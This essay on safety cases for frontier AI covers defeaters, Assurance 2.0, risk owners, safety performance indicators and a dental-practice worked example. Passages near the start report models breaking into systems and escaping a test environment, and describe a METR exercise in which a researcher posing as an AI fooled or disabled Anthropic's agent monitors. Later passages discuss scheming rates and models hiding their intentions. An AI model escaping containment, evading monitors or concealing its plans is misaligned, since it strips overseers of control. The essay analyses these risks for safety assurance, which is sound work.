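The claim that the strongest models cannot hack is no longer credible. Besides the three break-ins by Claude models, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Anthropic has also stopped relying on its models' inability to help with chemical and biological weapons for part of its safety argument. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the models as capable of helping with known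 weapons, and it has a separate threshold for novel ones.

Anthropic still claims that its models have limited ability to act covertly, but it no longer relies on that claim alone. The first of the eight claims in its August report is that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Others concern how likely misalignment is and whether safeguards would contain it. Anthropic also concedes in the report that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly as models grow. Relying on several claims is sounder than relying on inability alone, provided the claims don't all fail for the same reason.

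Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

An experiment inside Anthropic offers more direct evidence. A METR researcher spent weeks there playing the part of an AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but that monitors able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming as well would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion holds only while models have to write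 down their plans and somebody checks them. A model that could plan such an attack without leaving notes would be in the same position as the researcher, who got past the monitors.

The clearest example of an inability claim becoming harder to support over time concerns AI research. The worry is that models will speed up the development of their successors faster than safety work can keep up. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4 did not cross its threshold for this capability. In February 2026, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low.

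METR (2026) agreed with the February conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey that offered only coarse answers, and had counted one missing response as negative. METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It also objected that the argument ignored the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could automate all of it.

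By August the claim was weaker. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the new risk report as showing that an unreleased model called Model 2 completed 62.8% of a set of Anthropic's real research tasks, compared with 85% for the company's own researchers. Anthropic said that its models had not replaced its scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones, and that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. But its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvement, and SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

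METR then studied Anthropic with much greater access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. METR found that progress between October 2025 and October 2026 had been about twice as fast as in the previous 12 months, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still going at that pace. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, takes this to mean that Anthropic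 has crossed the threshold. There is some room for dispute, because METR compared progress with the previous 12 months, while Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

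Models still fail at parts of research that require judgement, but Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace anyway. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could cite these failures as evidence that AI cannot replace its researchers, but the acceleration did not require the abilities the models lacked.

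## Doubts, defeaters and revisable safety cases

Developers can rarely prove that they have listed every scenario, or that a capability their model lacked when tested is still missing a few months later. But they can write down what remains uncertain and what would change their minds. Safety engineers had developed several ways of doing this before AI companies started using safety cases.

### Removing reasons for doubt

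John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set out one such method in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). They start from an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon, that ruling out the ways a claim could be wrong justifies confidence in it. Collecting more favourable results of the same kind does much less to justify confidence. If the shuttle's engineers stage another 400 cut-ins on the same dry track, most of the reasons for doubting the shuttle will remain.

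Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater by the part of the argument they attack:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim itself may be false. The shuttle's brakes might weaken after a long descent.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The clock on the test track might run late, so that the recorded gaps are wrong.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that the claim follows from it. The traffic recordings from a dry June are accurate, but they don't show how the shuttle stops on a wet road.

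The engineers then look for evidence against each defeater. If the shuttle stops just as quickly after an hour of descents, they can rule out the first defeater, unless somebody points out that the mechanics had just fitted new brake pads. The engineers then have to address this doubt about their evidence too. A defeater they cannot remove becomes a residual doubt, provided they state its risk and somebody accepts that risk.

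Goodenough and colleagues write the result as a pair of numbers. If the engineers have removed three doubts out of four, their confidence is 3|4. This doesn't mean 75%, because the fourth doubt may matter more than the other three together. If a colleague thinks of a fifth doubt, the score drops to 3|5, although the shuttle is no more dangerous. A manager who judged the team by this score would encourage them to keep their doubts to themselves.

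### Is a list of doubts easier to complete?

Any objection to an argument has to attack its claim, its evidence or the step between them, so these three headings cover every possible objection. People can still miss specific objections under each heading, just as engineers forgot gravel and snow even though the six layers of a driving scene had a place for both.

More helpfully, doubts can be general. The single doubt "the list omits a class of scenario that matters" covers the crate, the brass band and every other omission without anyone having to think of them. The catch-all class "anything else" also covered them, but it made the list look complete. The general doubt stays visibly unresolved until the engineers have some evidence about it, such as an estimate of the missing mass.

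But engineers cannot tell from a general doubt what to investigate. They also need specific doubts, such as low sun behind a cyclist, and they can miss those just as they miss scenarios. Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many doubts they have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 doubts, the other lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's doubts, so it probably found about half of all the doubts there are, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects remain after a code inspection.

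The estimate is too low if the teams think alike. Two teams from the same company, with the same training and the same trust in their camera supplier, might write identical lists, and the formula would then give an estimate of zero missing scenarios. A second team is therefore more useful if it comes from elsewhere.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter approach in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020), which the external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case later used. Bloomfield and Rushby apply a standard from the theory of knowledge, called indefeasibility, instead of scoring confidence by the number of doubts removed. Under this standard, a reviewer should accept the conclusion only if no credible doubt remains that could overturn it. A meteorite could hit the shuttle, but that possibility would not change anyone's decision to run it, so the case can leave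 meteorites out.

They also want each step of the argument to be deductive as far as possible, meaning that its conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. "The model passed all 500 scenarios, so it is safe" is not deductive. To make it so, the author has to add the five premises of the coverage argument, which a reviewer can then challenge one at a time.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow a safety case to have residual doubts, but its author has to assess the risk from each doubt and from all of them together. Fifty independent doubts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of overturning the case, give almost a 5% chance that at least one of them does. That might be acceptable if failure would only leave a lift stuck, but not if it could kill people.

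Authors can also commission a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. Somebody would try to show that the shuttle will hit a car that cuts in, perhaps by combining worn tyres, rain and a van with a trailer. The engineers then have to say exactly where this argument fails, which is harder than answering a doubt they chose themselves.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby note that traditional assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. On this view, tests of an opaque model's behaviour cannot support a critical claim by themselves. Engineers who understand a brake can explain why it will also work at speeds they haven't tested, but they have no comparable explanation for a large neural network. They must rely on sampling, which takes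 a very large number of trials to establish a low upper limit on the failure rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby advise trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can check. The shuttle could have a separate radar-operated brake that stops it for any solid object ahead, regardless of how the main software interprets the scene. They concede that such guards often need machine learning themselves to perceive the world.

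This is convincing for rare and catastrophic failures. It is less helpful for a model that answers questions about swollen jaws, because no simple component can recognise bad medical advice. The demand is also stricter than necessary for common harms, where a random sample of conversations is enough.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away contrary evidence. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers start from possible accidents and ask how the system could cause them.

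The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people involved in the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had listed the hazards but left about 40% of them open and another 30% unclassified, and the aircraft kept flying with them unresolved.

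Defenders of safety cases accept the example but blame how people used the method. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that the method can degenerate into a bureaucratic exercise unless people also change how they think about safety.

Eliminative argumentation offers a more specific reply by making the search for flaws part of the author's job. But an author under pressure can fill the list with doubts that are easy to answer. Counter-cases are a better safeguard, at least if their writers don't suffer when a launch is late.

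Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, a framework for advanced AI, similarly suggest that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that British defence authorities examined and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That is a fair point about the term's history, but it doesn't show that a second document, written by people trying to prove the system dangerous, would be a bad idea. Such a document would answer much of Leveson's complaint.

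Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a related worry that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. Their reply defends safety cases done well, whereas Leveson is worried about how people will do them in practice. To help settle the disagreement, researchers could plant a serious flaw in a body of evidence, have some engineers write a safety case from it and others a hazard analysis, and count how many in each group find the flaw.

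### The whole system and its whole life

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York direct most of their criticism at the safety cases proposed for frontier AI, especially the frameworks of Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy and sort the possible arguments into four categories: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the model is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it.

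According to Feakins and colleagues, such cases call a system safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at deployment. They argue that no other safety-critical industry would accept this. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one of many steps. They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It should draw on a hazard log and name a risk owner, the person who decides whether to accept each residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

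They illustrate this with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge from its training data because there is too much data to check. It can train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but this works imperfectly, so the developer adds a further kind of safety training. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

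The comparison with aircraft engines has limits. An engineer can calculate how thickening a fan blade will change its strength, but nobody can calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine, and the developer still needs tests to check whether the decisions worked. Feakins and colleagues mention a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer may accept the remainder as residual risk. But those percentages come from tests, so a risk owner who accepted the remainder would also be accepting uncertainty about whether the model schemes more often in situations the tests didn't cover.

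A second difficulty is that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing extinction, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite, as Feakins and colleagues note. They suggest that a British principle helps. It requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a risk owner stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the principle works only if someone first puts a finite value on the harm or decides which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

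Ibrahim Habli is an author of both York papers. The critique asks for a longer view of the model's life, while the earlier BIG argument asks for a wider view of the system around the model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one connects the social and technical evidence, and a grounded one builds on established safety practice. Habli and colleagues divide the case into four parts, which might look like this for the dental practice that uses a model to handle appointments:

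| Part of the argument | A question for the dental practice |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Do patients who can't use the chat now wait longer for an appointment? |
| Safety of the whole system | If the model cancels the wrong appointment, will a receptionist notice? |
| Models trained for one purpose | Does the small model that flags urgent messages catch enough of them? |
| General-purpose model | Does the language model give harmful advice, or reveal patients' data when somebody tricks it? |

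Most work on frontier safety cases deals only with the last row, assessing whether a model has dangerous capabilities apart from any particular setting. Habli and colleagues call this work essential but want to connect it to the other three rows, since people come to harm through complete systems. They give the example of a model that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care, where a clinical claim and a technical claim each mean little alone. The clinical claim is that the model won't needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. The technical claim is that its designers penalised such recommendations in training.

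This suits the practice because it knows its own staff, patients and software. The company that built the language model can't write the first three rows for thousands of customers it doesn't know. It could state the conditions under which its own row holds, such as no access to patient records, and leave each customer to show that it meets them. Somebody still has to think of each hazard, but the four-part structure makes it easier to see where the hazard belongs.

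### Signals that void a claim

A safety case that continues through a system's life needs to be checked against what happens in use. The UL 4600 standard for autonomous vehicles does this with safety performance indicators. Koopman, one of the standard's main authors, explains that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that claim is false or at least in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. Ordinary performance figures, such as miles per crash, measure how well the system is doing but don't identify which part of the argument has failed.

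The shuttle's engineers could attach one signal to each premise of their coverage argument:

| Claim | Signal that voids it |
|---|---|
| The list omits nothing that matters | More than one in 1,000 randomly chosen recordings fits no class |
| The tested cut-ins stand for the others | The shuttle brakes late for a cut-in between two tested values |
| Very close cut-ins make up at most one in 10,000 scenarios | Four or more occur in ten days |
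| The simulator matches the street | Real stopping distances exceed simulated ones by more than 10% |
| Nothing important has changed | The supplier updates the software, or the council changes a junction |

Each signal has different consequences. If very close cut-ins are found to be common, the engineers have to recalculate the overall risk, but their test results remain valid. If the simulator is wrong, every result that came from it is in doubt. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which software would trace these consequences automatically.

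The third threshold is an example of how to choose a number. If the claim is true, a shuttle that meets 1,000 scenarios a day should see about one very close cut-in every ten days, and four or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If such cut-ins are ten times as common, the engineers should expect ten in that time, and the alarm is almost certain to go off. But 20 independent indicators like this one would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of ten-day periods, and staff would soon want to loosen the thresholds or would stop paying attention.

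Very close cut-ins give a warning before anybody is hurt. But if the shuttle actually crashes in one in 20,000 scenarios, its operator can expect to learn this from a crash, after about 20 days. For severe harms, the engineers therefore need indicators that measure milder events with the same causes. Waymo's first drives into closed freeway lanes, which injured nobody, were a warning of this kind.

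Some catastrophes may have no milder version. If a model hid its intentions until it could do great damage, its data would show no problems until then. Live data also cannot confirm a limit such as one in ten million per year, the objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. A single catastrophe would refute the claim, but too late to prevent the harm. For these harms, developers have to watch for signs that the case's premises no longer hold. For example, if a case relies on people reading the model's written reasoning, the developer should withdraw the case once the model can do dangerous tasks without writing its reasoning down. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, write in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

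The indicators are another list, so a danger that affects none of them will not trigger an alert. A safety case can allow for this by expiring on a fixed date even if there have been no alerts.

### OpenAI's guidelines

Several of these ideas appear in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes it harder to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

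卜淑情 describes OpenAI's procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its case, someone else looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI plans to pause every affected run immediately. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time.

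The dissent report is a modest counter-case, and the pauses are conditions for withdrawal. As usual, the monitoring may miss unknown types of misbehaviour, since OpenAI asks for a system that reliably catches known types.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers research, internal use and release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's approach comes closer to the through-life approach that Feakins and colleagues want, although they warn against splitting a safety case into separate cases for each stage. The 35-second halt limits harm only after a person or software has noticed a problem.

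Employees' ability to raise doubts matters as much as the procedure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had warned executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environment. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon after the September guidelines appeared. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

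One of the three dismissed researchers, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety-case programme. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but a dissent report is of little use if its author fears for their job. Korbak and colleagues also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. In November, OpenAI announced a first phase in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examining its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors' staff don't depend on OpenAI's managers for promotion, which should make it easier for them to say that a case has failed.

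### Rewriting "the model passed all 500 scenarios, so it is safe"

Suppose the supplier of the dental practice's appointment system sends it this sentence. The practice first needs to find out where the 500 scenarios came from. If the supplier's engineers made them up, a perfect score does not establish an upper limit on the rate of harmful replies to real patients. The practice therefore draws 500 messages at random from its spring records and has the model reply to each. A dentist reads the replies and finds none harmful.

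By the exact version of the 3/*p* rule, the rate of harmful replies is then below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But the dentist may have missed some. To check, the practice had mixed in 20 extra replies that it knew to be harmful, and the dentist caught 18. Dividing 0.6% by 0.9 gives a limit of about 0.66%, or one in 150. The claim can now read:

> From June to August, using the current model and the three calendar commands, the system will give harmful advice in at most one in 150 replies. This limit holds with 95% confidence, provided summer messages are like spring ones.

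The lead dentist, as risk owner, signs for four residual doubts:

- The test covered single replies, and a long exchange may go wrong later on.
- Patients on holiday may ask about emergencies abroad, which the spring records hardly include.
- Twenty planted replies are a small sample. The dentist's true detection rate could be as low as 72%, which would raise the limit to about one in 120.
- The limit treats all harmful advice alike, but telling a patient with a spreading infection to wait could be fatal. The software therefore passes any message that mentions swelling, bleeding or trouble breathing to a receptionist. It may miss a patient who writes "my face has blown up".

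The practice will withdraw the claim, and have receptionists answer every message, if any of the following happens:

- The supplier changes the model, or the practice adds a command such as sending emails.
- A dentist who reads 200 random replies a month finds four or more harmful ones.
- A patient comes to serious harm after following the system's advice.
- August ends and nobody has renewed the claim.

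If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the monthly check will give a false alarm about 3% of the time. It would catch a rate of twice the limit in only about one month in five. Reading more replies would make the check more sensitive.

With the new claim, the practice can also see that it would be accepting up to 1.3 harmful replies a week, or one in 150 of its 200 weekly replies. If that is too many, a receptionist or dentist could approve every reply before it goes out. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the practice would need about 3,300 reviewed replies with none found harmful, assuming that the reviewers also catch nine in ten harmful replies. It would review that many in about 17 weeks.
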